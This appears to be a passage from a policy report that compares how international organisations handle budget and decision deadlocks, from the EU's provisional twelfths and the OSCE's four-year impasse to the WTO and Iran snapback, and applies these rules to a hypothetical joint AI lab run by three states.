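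Some experimental evidence suggests that misplaced confidence can make bargaining fail. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, people bargained after performing an easy or a hard task, and bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy one. The failures came when there was little to share. When there was a lot, every pair agreed, even after the easy task, and most split it equally.

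### When people give up their safeguards

A long deadlock may also lead members to abandon the voting rule. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra studied this with 243 people in Uruguay in 2019 (*Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, 2023). The participants played citizens who earned more if the government adopted the right policy, and the computer played an executive and a legislature.

In each of 14 scenarios, the participants chose between two rules. Under checks and balances, a reform passed only if both branches wanted it. Under special powers, the executive decided alone, but the participant paid a fee, which stood for corruption. Participants knew the odds that the reform was good (90% in some groups and 20% in others), but not whether it actually was. They also knew whether each branch was biased or always proposed the right policy. Gridlock occurred when the executive proposed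 a reform and the legislature blocked it.

Without gridlock, participants chose special powers 10.2% of the time. The next table shows how much this rate rose under each kind of gridlock. The expected gains and losses, in points, exclude one of the seven groups, where the fee was so high that special powers were never profitable.

| Type of gridlock | Expected result of choosing special powers | Increase in choice of special powers |
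|---|---|---|
| Both branches biased, reform probably good | Gain of 40 | 31 percentage points |
| Unbiased executive, so reform certainly good | Gain of 56 | 49 percentage points |
| Both branches biased, reform probably harmful | Loss of 72 | 19 percentage points |
| Unbiased legislature, so reform certainly harmful | Loss of 104 | 10 percentage points |

The first two results make sense, because special powers allowed a good reform. The last two surprised Forteza and colleagues, because some participants paid to remove a safeguard that protected them from a bad policy. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since participants answered almost 88% of the test questions correctly at the start of this stage.

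The 19-point increase is less certain than the others. It lost statistical significance when Forteza and colleagues grouped the results by session and corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. They also asked participants in every scenario whether there was gridlock, which may have made gridlock seem more important.

Volunteers playing for at most about $15 are in a very different position from governments with a frontier model. Still, the experiment suggests that C takes a risk if its veto keeps the lab deadlocked, because A and B may then support emergency powers for the director, even when C is right about the danger.

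### When members disagree about the danger

Most of these models assume that the parties know what each outcome is worth, or at least the odds. On day 45, however, the three states disagree about this. A thinks continuing is profitable, and C thinks it might be catastrophic.

Under Nash's formula, the state that most fears the default concedes the most to avoid it. Suppose the default is to continue, and C values that at −40 instead of 10 because of the risk, while A still values it at 60. The deal worth 100 points then gives A all 100 and C nothing, compared with 75 and 25 before. If A came to share C's fear and also lowered its value for the default by 50 points, the division would return to 75 and 25. Evidence about the risk can therefore change the terms of a deal as well as the chance of reaching one.

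The calculation also assumes C considers the deal safe. If C thinks finishing the run under stricter tests is still too dangerous, the deal isn't worth 100 points, and there may be no division that both states prefer to the default.

The default also affects what C has reason to reveal. If the run continues during a deadlock, C weakens its position by admitting how frightened it is, because A can then demand more in return for stopping. If the run freezes, A needs C's consent to resume, and C can exaggerate its fear to demand more in return.

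## How do international organisations keep running without an agreed budget?

An international organisation usually needs a new budget every year, but it has to pay its staff in January even if its members haven't agreed on one. Some organisations therefore keep spending at roughly last year's level. This "continue" default has been used for decades and keeps an organisation open, but it works much better for paying salaries than it would for managing frontier AI.

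### Monthly twelfths in the European Union

If the European Union starts a year without a budget, it falls back on a system that officials call provisional twelfths. The rules are in Article 315 of the EU's main operating treaty, among its *Institutional and Financial Provisions*. They apply separately to each chapter of the budget, which is a block of related spending:

1. Divide the chapter's budget for last year by twelve. The EU can spend no more than this each month.
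2. Divide the chapter's amount in the draft of the new budget by twelve. If the result is lower, it becomes the monthly limit.
3. If a chapter needs more than a twelfth of last year's money, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can propose a higher amount and the Council (the member governments) can authorise it, though the limit from the draft still applies. The European Parliament then has thirty days to reduce the extra spending. If it does nothing, the Council's decision takes effect.

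Suppose a chapter of the EU budget had €120 million last year. If the draft budget would raise that to €150 million, the EU can still spend only €10 million a month during a deadlock. If the draft would cut it to €96 million, the limit falls to €8 million a month. A deadlock therefore postpones every increase but lets a proposed cut take effect immediately, so governments that want to shrink a programme have less reason to settle than those that want to expand it.

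Equal monthly portions don't suit every kind of spending. The EU's financial rules distinguish payments from commitments, which are legal promises to pay later. Commitments can reach a quarter of last year's total immediately, plus a twelfth for each month that has passed. A British minister told Parliament that the Commission needed this flexibility for farm spending, which came disproportionately early in the year (Hansard, 1989).

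The same minister listed the years in which provisional twelfths had applied so far: 1980, 1985, 1987 and 1988. The causes varied. The European Parliament rejected the draft budget for 1985 by 390 votes to 5, according to Hansard (1985). For 1987, it voted for a budget that broke an 8.1% limit on increases, and the Council refused to raise the limit, according to Hansard (1986). In January 1988 the Council had not produced a draft, so the Commission's preliminary draft supplied the second limit, according to Hansard (1988).

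The budget for 1986 failed halfway through the year, when the European Court of Justice ruled on 3 July that the procedure for adopting it was incomplete. The institutions adopted an agreed budget a week later, on 10 July, according to Hansard (1987).

The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for a group of EU countries, has almost the same rule in its statute, published by the European Patent Office. The court's Budget Committee can authorise spending above the monthly twelfth. But this same committee has failed to adopt the budget, so members who disagree about the whole budget must still agree about part of it before the court can spend more.

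### When a seven-year framework runs out

The EU's annual budgets must also stay within ceilings that the members set in a multi-year framework, currently for 2021 to 2027. A new framework requires the Parliament's consent and a unanimous Council, so any of the 27 governments can block it. If there is no new framework in time, the ceilings for the last year stay in force until there is one, under Article 312(4), also in the treaty's *Institutional and Financial Provisions*. Under the regulation for the current framework, on EUR-Lex, the 2027 ceilings would be extended in this way.

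A ceiling only limits spending, however. To spend money on a programme, the EU normally also needs a "basic act", which the EU's financial rules (reproduced by EU Monitor) define as a law that provides the legal basis for an action and for the spending on it. A new programme without a basic act gets nothing from the automatic extension, and an old programme can lose its legal basis if its basic act has an expiry date.

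This problem worried the Parliament in 2020, when talks on the current framework were running late. The European Parliament's *A safety net to protect the beneficiaries of EU programmes* (2020) put the automatic ceiling for 2021 at €172 billion, or 1.15% of the members' gross national income. The Commission had proposed a lower figure, 1.11%, for the new framework. But many programmes, including regional aid, research and the Erasmus student exchanges, would expire at the end of 2020, according to the European Parliament's *Long-term EU budget* (2020). The EU would then have had no legal basis for spending much of the money the ceiling allowed.

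The Parliament voted 616 to 29 to ask the Commission for a plan to extend the programmes. It wanted to protect the people who relied on them, but also to strengthen its bargaining position. It had declared that it would not let time pressure force it into a bad agreement, and a reliable extension would have made it easier to hold out for a better one. The institutions adopted the new framework that December, just before the old one expired, so nobody found out how many programmes would have stopped.

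The question could arise again in 2028, when the EU's next long-term budget is due to start. The European Commission has proposed €1,984 billion for 2028 to 2034, or 1.26% of gross national income. According to the Council of the EU, leaders wanted a deal by the end of 2026 to leave a year for the legislation. In November António Costa, who chairs their summits, suggested cutting the Commission's total by 10%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026). Some governments wanted to cut more, but most opposed this.

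EU leaders gave up on budget talks on 27 November after more than twelve hours and will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026). President Macron has said he cannot negotiate after 31 December because France's presidential election in April will be too close. If the EU still has no long-term budget when 2028 begins, the 2027 spending ceilings will carry over, but programmes whose authorising laws expire in 2027 will need separate extensions.

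### The OSCE's four years without a budget

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose work includes election observation and field missions, relied on continuation for much longer. Its 57 participating states adopt its budget by consensus, and it had no agreed budget from 1 January 2022 (Büser, 2026, *Report of OSCE PA Treasurer Johan Büser*). It received monthly allotments based on its 2021 budget of €138.2 million, or about €11.5 million a month.

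Several states vetoed the OSCE budget for different reasons. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* that Russia objected mainly to the activities of the OSCE's human rights office. Armenia and Azerbaijan objected to the organisation's work on their conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. In late 2025 the United States demanded cuts of more than 10% and signalled that it might otherwise leave. A lower total might have satisfied the United States, but it would not have addressed the objections of Armenia and Azerbaijan.

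The allotments lost value every year. In *Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council*, OSCE Secretary General Sinirlioğlu (2025) said that by October 2025 prices in Austria, where the organisation has its headquarters, had risen by 27.4% since the last agreed budget. At Austrian prices, €138.2 million then bought what about €108 million had bought when that budget was agreed. Prices will have moved differently in the countries where the field missions work. Some parts of the organisation had left 20% to 30% of their posts vacant. The Secretariat was €2.1 million short and warned that it might be unable to pay for energy and basic computer services.

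Although the members could not agree on a budget, they had agreed to authorise extra spending to cover earlier shortfalls, and Sinirlioğlu asked them to do so again if they could not settle the budget within weeks. But they did not update the list of approved posts, which was tied to the budget. In *Presentation of the 2026 Unified Budget Proposal*, the British ambassador, Holland (2025), said this had made it harder for the OSCE to respond to new needs. Sinirlioğlu complained that to make the cuts members were demanding, managers also needed freedom to move posts.

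Permission to spend did not guarantee that members would pay, either. According to Büser, members owed the OSCE €23.9 million at the end of 2025, about 17% of its 2021 budget.

On 19 March 2026, the states agreed on a budget of €123.1 million, 10.9% below the last one, from 2021. After adjusting for the Austrian inflation that Sinirlioğlu cited, the cut was about 30%. Sinirlioğlu had proposed about €161 million, 16.6% above the 2021 budget. The OSCE (2026) announced that more than 100 of about 2,000 staff would have to leave.

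The OSCE agreed its next budget on time, announcing a consensus on 27 November 2026 for the 2027 budget. Russia's envoy, quoted by Mamrov (2026) in the Russian state outlet Vesti, said that the budget is €123.2 million and that spending on the human rights institutions Moscow criticises will stay at the 2026 level. The envoy said Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its comments. That is Russia's account of its own success, but it fits the figures. The consensus rule is unchanged, so the same kind of impasse could recur, as *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026) warns.

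### Did continuation save the OSCE or prolong the deadlock?

It probably did both. Without the monthly allotments, the OSCE would have lost its authority to pay staff in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Reopening it would then have required the consent of all 57 states, including Russia and Ukraine, and it seems unlikely that they would have agreed.

But the allotments also made the deadlock easier to bear. Alesina and Drazen's model predicts longer delays when the parties can adapt to a bad situation. The OSCE kept working, so no state that blocked its budget had to accept responsibility for closing it. A state that wanted a smaller organisation got one gradually, as inflation reduced what the allotments could buy.

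The deadlock ended after Armenia and Azerbaijan had dropped their dispute over the OSCE's role, the United States had threatened to leave, and the Secretariat had begun to run out of money. We can't tell from one case which of these mattered most. If it was the shortage of money, continuation delayed an agreement until continuation itself was barely keeping the organisation running.

The United States has the opposite default. When Congress passes no funding law, most federal agencies lose their authority to spend and must send staff home, except those doing work such as protecting lives and property. A shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, ending on 12 November. Hundreds of thousands of employees stayed at home, and many others worked without pay.

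The lapse in US funding led to a deal within weeks, whereas the OSCE took more than four years to reach one. But the US deal funded most agencies only until 30 January 2026, so Congress had to negotiate again within eleven weeks. It also left out the extension of health insurance subsidies that the Democrats had held out for. The threat of a lapse helps the side that can bear it longer, which may not be the side with the better policy. American legislators also face voters who notice closed offices, whereas few voters would notice if an OSCE mission closed.

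### A joint AI lab on last year's budget

Suppose a joint AI lab spends $1 billion in its first year. It spends $600 million on one frontier training run, $250 million on inference (running finished models for users) and $150 million on upkeep, including salaries and security. The members can't agree on another budget, so under the charter each item continues at last year's level. But the cost of a frontier training run triples every year. These figures are invented.

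| Year | Cost of a frontier run | Training budget | Share of the run it covers | Share if the lab also ends inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $600 million | 100% | Not needed |
| 2 | $1.8 billion | $600 million | 33% | 47% |
| 3 | $5.4 billion | $600 million | 11% | 16% |

The lab can pay its guards and serve its users indefinitely, but it cannot afford the next frontier run, even if it stops serving users to save money. The "continue" default therefore in effect freezes frontier training. This would largely hold even if costs grew more slowly. Abecassis and colleagues' projections for 2027 and 2028 imply that the leading run becomes about 2.4 times as expensive in a year. At that rate, the training budget would cover 42% of a frontier run in year 2 and 17% in year 3.

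A state that wants to slow AI down would still gain less from the budget rule than it might expect. Training methods improve, so $600 million would probably produce a better model in year 2 than in year 1. The lab would fall behind richer rivals, but its own models could still become more capable and more dangerous. A state worried about danger would need a limit on training itself.

Monthly instalments could cause trouble even sooner. A twelfth of $600 million is $50 million, but a 90-day run costing $600 million requires about $200 million a month. If the lab copied the EU's rules, it could commit half of the $600 million by the end of the third month but pay out only a quarter. It could not repeat even last year's run on the same schedule unless it had already paid for the computing power or its suppliers agreed to wait for payment.

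The limit based on the draft budget would also give power to whoever writes the draft. If the draft set aside $240 million for training, the monthly limit would fall from $50 million to $20 million before anyone had voted on the cut. The EU can accept this partly because the Commission writes the draft and is supposed to serve the whole Union. A lab's members would have to decide whether they trusted their director with the same power.

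The EU's separation of money from legal authority may be more useful to a lab. The lab's charter could permanently authorise salaries, security and safety testing, but require new authorisation for each training run. In a deadlock, security would continue, but the money for new training runs would go unspent. Without that separation, the director could argue that last year's training budget was permission to train again.

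Members who wanted to stay at the frontier might ask for a default budget that rises automatically. Sinirlioğlu supported automatic adjustment for inflation at the OSCE, where the main problem was the rising cost of the same work. Adjusting for ordinary inflation would help the lab very little. A 3% increase would raise its training budget to $618 million, while a frontier run would cost $1.8 billion.

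If the charter tied the training budget to the cost of a frontier run instead, the lab's total budget would rise from $1 billion to $2.2 billion in year 2 without a vote. Members who wanted to expand would then have no reason to compromise. A member that objected could still refuse to pay its share, and the shortfall might stop the run.

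## Can a group act when one member refuses?

An organisation can put off a disagreement by running on last year's budget. Some organisations also have rules for acting despite an objection. The mildest only make it more awkward to object, while under the strongest a measure takes effect unless the members vote to stop it.

### Silence procedures

Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and the proposal passes without a vote if no member objects by then.

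Under the OSCE's rules of procedure (2006), the chair suggests the silence procedure at a meeting, and a single objection there rules it out. If nobody objects, any state can still block the decision by sending the chair a written objection or amendment before the deadline.

At NATO, a government breaks the silence by sending a formal letter to the Secretary General. *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (Gallis, 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the silence procedure can help a reluctant government by allowing it to let a measure pass without speaking for or against it in front of its allies. Governments can also stay quiet under NATO's ordinary consensus rule. Greece was deeply uncomfortable about going to war with Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, but it chose not to object because it knew its allies wanted to act.

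NATO's silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects in writing, failed in February 2003. The United States had asked NATO to plan the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war. France, Germany and Belgium each objected by letter. They thought that agreeing would amount to accusing Iraq of obstructing UN weapons inspectors, a charge they considered unproven, and would provide a pretext for war. Gallis suggests that the procedure works better against a lone objector, who may keep quiet to avoid isolation.

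The allies then bypassed France by moving the decision to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left the alliance's military structure in 1966. When the United States took Turkey's request there, Germany dropped its objection, and Belgium, now alone, did the same. Secretary General Robertson told reporters that he would have preferred a decision by all 19 members, according to NATO (2003). The EU made a comparable move in December 2025, when it changed the legal basis for freezing Russian assets so that a single government could no longer end the freeze.

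A joint AI lab could not count on this solution, since its members would probably sit on every important committee. A and B might instead offer to finish the run at their own expense. Gallis describes a similar idea for NATO, in which willing countries would run an operation and the full council would let them use shared equipment without endorsing the operation. Some officials replied that small members might still insist on a say because they had helped pay for the equipment. C could make the same argument, having paid for a third of the lab's machines.

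The UN General Assembly adopted a silence procedure when the pandemic stopped it from meeting. *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) allowed the Assembly's president to circulate draft decisions for at least 72 hours. The Assembly passed seven resolutions and 13 decisions between 27 March and 14 May, according to the UN's *Amid COVID-19 Pandemic, General Assembly, in Silence Procedure, Adopts 7 Resolutions*.

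But the UN General Assembly normally decides by majority vote, so the silence procedure gave each of its 193 members a veto they did not usually have. *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly, excluding elections* (2020), a draft the Assembly's president proposed in June, would have let members vote without meeting. That draft also went through the silence procedure and failed because a member objected.

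The same month, the United Kingdom broke the silence on behalf of six countries over a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. They objected to the phrase "shared vision for a common future", reportedly because it resembled a Chinese Communist Party slogan, according to *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution* by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. Compromise wording passed under a new silence procedure within days. The deadline probably helped, because the quarrel was about one phrase and nobody wanted to lose the declaration.

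In the running example, a silence procedure would not overcome C's objection, because C could block the decision by sending a letter. It might help if C were merely uneasy about the day-45 test and did not want the blame for stopping a $2.8 billion run. But it is a poor way to approve something dangerous, because a government still waiting for its own experts to study the test might miss a 72-hour deadline, and the others would then treat its silence as consent.

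Members can also reduce the number of decisions that need consensus. During the Kosovo war, NATO's governments sorted targets into three phases. The council had to approve each move to the next phase, but not strikes on individual targets. A lab could similarly approve its training runs in stages, though a dispute at the end of a stage, like the one on day 45, would still have to go back to the members.

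### Consensus minus one

Consensus minus one removes the veto of the state that a decision concerns. The CSCE, the OSCE's forerunner, introduced it in Prague in January 1992, while Yugoslavia was breaking up. The rule applies only to "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of a state's commitments (CSCE, 1992). Even then, the other states can only make political declarations or take political steps outside that state's territory.

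The member states of the CSCE, now the OSCE, first used their power to act without one member's consent in May 1992, against Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry 1998) recounts that, because of the war in Bosnia, they decided to act on the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent until 30 June. In July they excluded Yugoslavia from the Helsinki summit and all later meetings. In a statement published by the United Nations, Yugoslavia protested that it was losing its right to take part in decisions about crises on its own territory.

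The suspension ended Yugoslavia's veto but gave the other states little control over what it did at home. They still expected it to keep its commitments and pay 0.55% of the budget. In July 1993, monitors had to leave Kosovo and two other regions because Yugoslavia refused to extend the agreement that let them work there, according to the OSCE Mission in Kosovo's *Missions in Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina deployed*. The OSCE wanted the monitors back before it would consider lifting the suspension, but Yugoslavia wanted the suspension lifted first.

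The other states had planned to review the suspension by 13 October 1992, but Yugoslavia did not return until 7 November 2000, according to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*. Perry noted in 1998 that Russia generally favoured readmission, but that a formal debate might end without consensus and expose the members' divisions. The suspension had become the default, so it continued if the members avoided the debate.

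The OSCE has not used the rule against any other state. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine wanted the OSCE to remove Russia, but the rule requires every state except the offender to agree. The Security and Human Rights Monitor reported that Belarus and other Russian allies would probably have refused. Diplomats told the Monitor that creating a new procedure for removing a member would also require consensus, so Russia could have vetoed that too.

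Consensus minus one could not have resolved the OSCE's long budget deadlock, because several states objected and vetoing a budget is not the gross violation of commitments that the rule requires. The OSCE has one other exception to consensus, "consensus minus two", under which ministers can tell two states in a dispute to seek conciliation even if both object. The OSCE says it has never used this exception.

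A joint AI lab could adopt consensus minus one for cases of cheating. If A secretly copied the model weights, B and C could suspend A without its consent. But if B sided with A, C could not suspend A alone, and if the data centre were in A, A would still control the machines after being suspended. The rule would not help A and B on day 45 either, because C has broken no commitment by asking for a pause. The members could let any two of them override the third in all cases, but that would be majority voting.

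### Thresholds that fall with time

A charter can also let an objector delay a decision without blocking it forever. Under the 1964 interim agreement that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat, a decision needed fewer votes after sixty days (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966).

Members had votes in proportion to their financial shares, and the United States started with 61 of 100. If the members could not agree unanimously, most decisions needed a simple majority. For 14 important matters, supporters needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held, which initially meant 73.5. After sixty days, the margin for some of these matters fell to 8.5 votes, which lowered the total to 69.5.

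The United States could block a decision at either threshold because the other members had only 39 votes between them. At the lower margin of 8.5 votes, it could pass a decision with the support of just Canada, Australia and Japan, which had 3.75, 2.75 and 2 votes.

| Partners of the United States | Their votes | Enough in the first sixty days? | Enough afterwards, where the lower margin applied? |
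|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and Italy | 10.7 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

The European members could therefore block a decision together for sixty days, but after that the United States could go ahead if all three of its other partners agreed. Their support might no longer be enough as Intelsat grew, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing everyone else's share in proportion. If new members took the full 17%, the three partners would have only about 7 points together, and the United States would need a fourth partner.

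The lower margin applied to fewer decisions than later summaries suggest. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists decisions on satellite systems, budgets, contracts and launches, but the treaty allows the lower margin for these only for the first two phases of the project, from the experimental satellite planned for 1965 to basic global coverage planned for late 1967. The margin stayed at 12.5, however long the members argued, for later improvements and for other important matters, including the prices Intelsat charged and any call for extra contributions.

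The founders thus protected the initial system from a lasting European veto but left more room for deadlock once it was running. Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. The voting record alone cannot show whether the threat of a lower threshold encouraged them to compromise or whether they had few serious disputes.

Sixty days would be far too long for a dispute on day 45, because the run would either finish before the threshold fell or stand idle for two months.

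Suppose instead that continuing needed all three votes for one week and two votes after that. C could force a one-week pause and use it to repeat the safety test. At $31 million a day, this would cost at most about $220 million. A and B could then resume without C, whatever the test found. Because they would only have to wait, they might stop listening to C on the first day.

If C cared mainly about safety, it would want the opposite rule, under which stopping became easier with time. Stopping might need two votes at first, but only one if the researchers could not explain the test within a week.

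### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Under reverse consensus, a measure takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this rule to adopt reports by panels of trade experts on whether a member has broken its obligations. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, the members adopt a panel's report within sixty days unless one side appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it.

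Before the WTO began work in 1995, its predecessor adopted dispute reports by ordinary consensus, so the losing country could block a ruling against itself. Under reverse consensus, the WTO adopts a report unless its members agree by consensus to reject it. The winning country can therefore save the report by objecting to its rejection, and it has a strong reason to do so. The members have never rejected a report this way.

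But the WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing judges to its Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven members and needs three to hear each appeal. The United States complained under several presidents that the judges were exceeding their authority, and it blocked new appointments. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, so the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals.

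Countries that lose a dispute at the World Trade Organization have their old veto back, because a report under appeal cannot take effect until the appeal is over, and the appeals court has no judges. Indonesia used this veto in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. By 2025, 130 members were backing a proposal to start filling the empty seats, but the United States still refused.

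In April 2020 the EU, China and others set up a substitute for the WTO's blocked appeals process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree in advance to send their appeals against each other to arbitrators. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen chips. The second, in July 2025, went largely in the EU's favour against China. By the time the United Kingdom joined in June 2025, the MPIA covered more than 50 WTO members, counting the EU's countries separately, but not the United States, which had caused the deadlock. The arrangement therefore restores appeals between countries that want them, but it cannot bind the United States.

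A joint AI lab could use reverse consensus for safety decisions. If independent testers recommended a pause, the run would stop unless all three states voted to reject the recommendation, so C alone could uphold a pause. But if the members appointed the testers by consensus, A could block new appointments until no testers were left to recommend one. The charter could prevent this by keeping testers in office until the members agreed on replacements.

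### Snapback sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council went further in Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran and lifted UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted a way to bring the sanctions back if Iran broke the deal, without giving Russia or China a chance to veto their return. The solution, known as snapback, worked as follows:

1. A state in the deal notified the Council that another was failing to meet its commitments in a significant way.
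2. The Council had thirty days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

A resolution needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United Kingdom or France could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that would have kept them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, because it did not require a Council vote.

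France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension to allow more talks failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its dispute procedure, so their notification was invalid. On 18 October, when Resolution 2231 would have expired without a snapback, they joined Iran in declaring that the resolution had ended. The EU had already restored its own sanctions in September.

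The snapback clause prevented a veto, as intended, and under its procedure the sanctions were back in force, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them. Because the sanctions returned automatically, the dispute shifted to whether anyone had validly triggered the clause. The same dispute had arisen in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger a snapback after leaving the deal and most of the Council replied that it was no longer entitled to do so.

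If the lab copied this timetable, C could give notice on day 45, and the run would stop on day 75 unless all three states voted to continue. By then they would have spent about $930 million more, and the run would be within 15 days of finishing. An immediate stop would suit C better, but it would also make the clause more useful to a holdout. At the WTO, a panel has to find against a country before reverse consensus applies, whereas under Resolution 2231 one state's complaint was enough to start the 30-day period.

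A could also respond as Russia and China did, by declaring C's notice invalid and keeping the machines on. The model would then continue to train in A's data centre, even though C was right under the charter. C might therefore ask for the stop to be built into the lab's equipment, for example through access keys that expire unless all three states renew them.

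## What happens when two members have equal votes?

Most ways of getting round an objector need a third member. If B leaves the running example, A and C have one vote each, so every disagreement is a tie. Consensus minus one doesn't help either, because if A suspended C, A would be the only member left and the joint lab would have become a national one.

A lab run by the United States and China alone would have this problem from the first day, as would the two-member Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The Indus commission, which has one commissioner each from India and Pakistan, already has it, as do companies with two equal owners.

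The default outcome matters more with two members than with three. If A and C tie over the day-45 test and the charter lets the run continue, A wins, and it will win every later tie in which it prefers to continue. Equal votes therefore give the two states equal power only if the charter also has a fair way to break ties.

### The International Joint Commission

The United States and Canada have had equal representation on the International Joint Commission for more than a century. Britain signed the Boundary Waters Treaty on Canada's behalf in 1909 to settle disputes over the rivers and lakes along the border, according to the preamble in the International Joint Commission's *Boundary Waters Treaty*. Each country has three commissioners, and a majority of the commissioners can decide. When all six attend, a decision needs four votes, so at least one commissioner from each country has to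 support it.

Under Article VIII, the Commission approves or rejects dams and other works that would change water levels across the border. If it divides evenly, the commissioners on each side send a separate report to their own government, and the governments try to agree. The treaty sets no deadline for agreement, and a project that needs approval cannot go ahead in the meantime.

The governments can also ask the Commission to study a problem and recommend a solution, which they are free to ignore. If the Commission's vote is tied, it again produces separate reports.

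Article X offers a binding decision. Both governments must consent to use it, and on the American side the Senate must too. If the commissioners tie, an umpire decides, and the umpire's decision is final, according to the copy of the treaty held by the US Bureau of Reclamation. The treaty borrows its method for choosing the umpire from the Hague Convention of 1907:

1. The two governments agree on a third country, which chooses the umpire.
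2. If they cannot agree on one, each names a different country, and those two countries choose together.
3. If those countries have not agreed within two months, each proposes two candidates, and the umpire is drawn by lot.

This procedure always produces an umpire if both governments take part, but they have never used it, probably because neither wanted to give an outsider the final say over its rivers. *Respecting Boundaries*, in Canada's History, instead attributes this to the commissioners, most of whom were technocrats with no training in international law. But the governments could have appointed lawyers if they had wanted binding rulings.

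### Why the commissioners rarely split

The International Joint Commission first met in 1912 and has resolved more than 100 matters, according to its own *History of the IJC*. Its members have seldom divided along national lines. One of the few well-known splits concerned the Waterton and Belly rivers, which flow from Montana into Alberta. In the 1950s the two sides could not agree on how to share the water and reported separately. The governments did not settle the question, and Canada later dammed the Waterton on its own side of the border.

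One explanation for why such splits are rare is that the commissioners do not formally act as delegates. The treaty requires each of them to declare in writing that they will act impartially. Another is that they seldom have to argue about basic facts, because experts from both countries study the problem first. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that the Commission supervised more than 20 expert boards and task forces in 2019, drawing on about 300 people.

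The governments also choose most of the questions the International Joint Commission studies. The treaty lets either government request a study alone, but in practice they ask together, so either can usually keep a dispute from the Commission. The Ktunaxa Nation, whose territory spans the border, spent years seeking a study of pollution in the Elk-Kootenai/y watershed, but the two governments requested one only in March 2024, according to the Commission's *Boards, Studies, and Committee*. The Commission's record would probably look worse if the governments had referred every hard case as soon as it arose.

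A two-member lab could copy the joint experts, but it could not keep a dispute like the one on day 45 off the agenda. The lab could also give each state three commissioners instead of one delegate. Suppose all three of A's commissioners want to continue, and each of C's has an independent 20% chance of agreeing with them. The chance that at least one of C's agrees is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single delegate. The advantage disappears if C tells all three how to vote, as a government frightened by the test probably would.

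The two sides have equal votes only if both governments keep their seats filled. In *The system is broken*, Hendriks complained that vacancies had left Canada with one commissioner against three Americans. In a lab with the same rule, a state that was slow to replace two commissioners could lose a vote on training three to one.

### Itaipu

Brazil and Paraguay each own half of Itaipu, the company that runs a huge hydroelectric dam on their border. Its founding treaty, the *Treaty concerning the hydroelectric utilization of the water resources* (United Nations, 1974), gives each government six of the 12 seats on the governing council. If one delegation is smaller at a meeting, the other can cast only as many votes as the smaller one, so neither country can outvote the other because of absences. But a majority of each country's councillors must attend, so either side can prevent a decision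 by keeping three of its councillors away.

The treaty also requires the governments to settle disagreements over its meaning without interrupting the dam's operation. But it has no equivalent of the EU's provisional twelfths for a year without a budget. In a budget deadlock, the dam keeps running, but the company may lose its authority to make payments.

Brazil and Paraguay deadlocked over the Itaipu dam's budget in January 2024. Itaipu had finished paying off the dam's construction debt in February 2023. Those payments had taken almost 70% of a budget of about $3.5 billion a year, according to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato, so the two countries had to decide who would benefit from the saving. Each is entitled to half the electricity, but Paraguay uses far less than that and sells the rest to Brazil. Brazil wanted a lower tariff, but according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil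 and Paraguay deadlocked over Itaipu dam* (2024), Paraguay wanted to return from $16.71 per kilowatt-month to the 2022 level of $20.75. They set a provisional tariff of $17.66 in late 2023 but could not agree on a permanent one, and without it they could not agree on a budget.

The company's employees were among the first to suffer. Itaipu was late with holiday pay and an advance on the annual bonus known as the thirteenth salary, and told staff it was waiting for funds to be released. A labour judge in the Brazilian city of Foz do Iguaçu ordered it to pay January salaries on the usual date, 25 January, or face a fine of 300,000 reais a day, and froze some of its money to ensure payment. The order covered only members of the union that had sued, and Itaipu's lawyers warned that contractors might also go unpaid.

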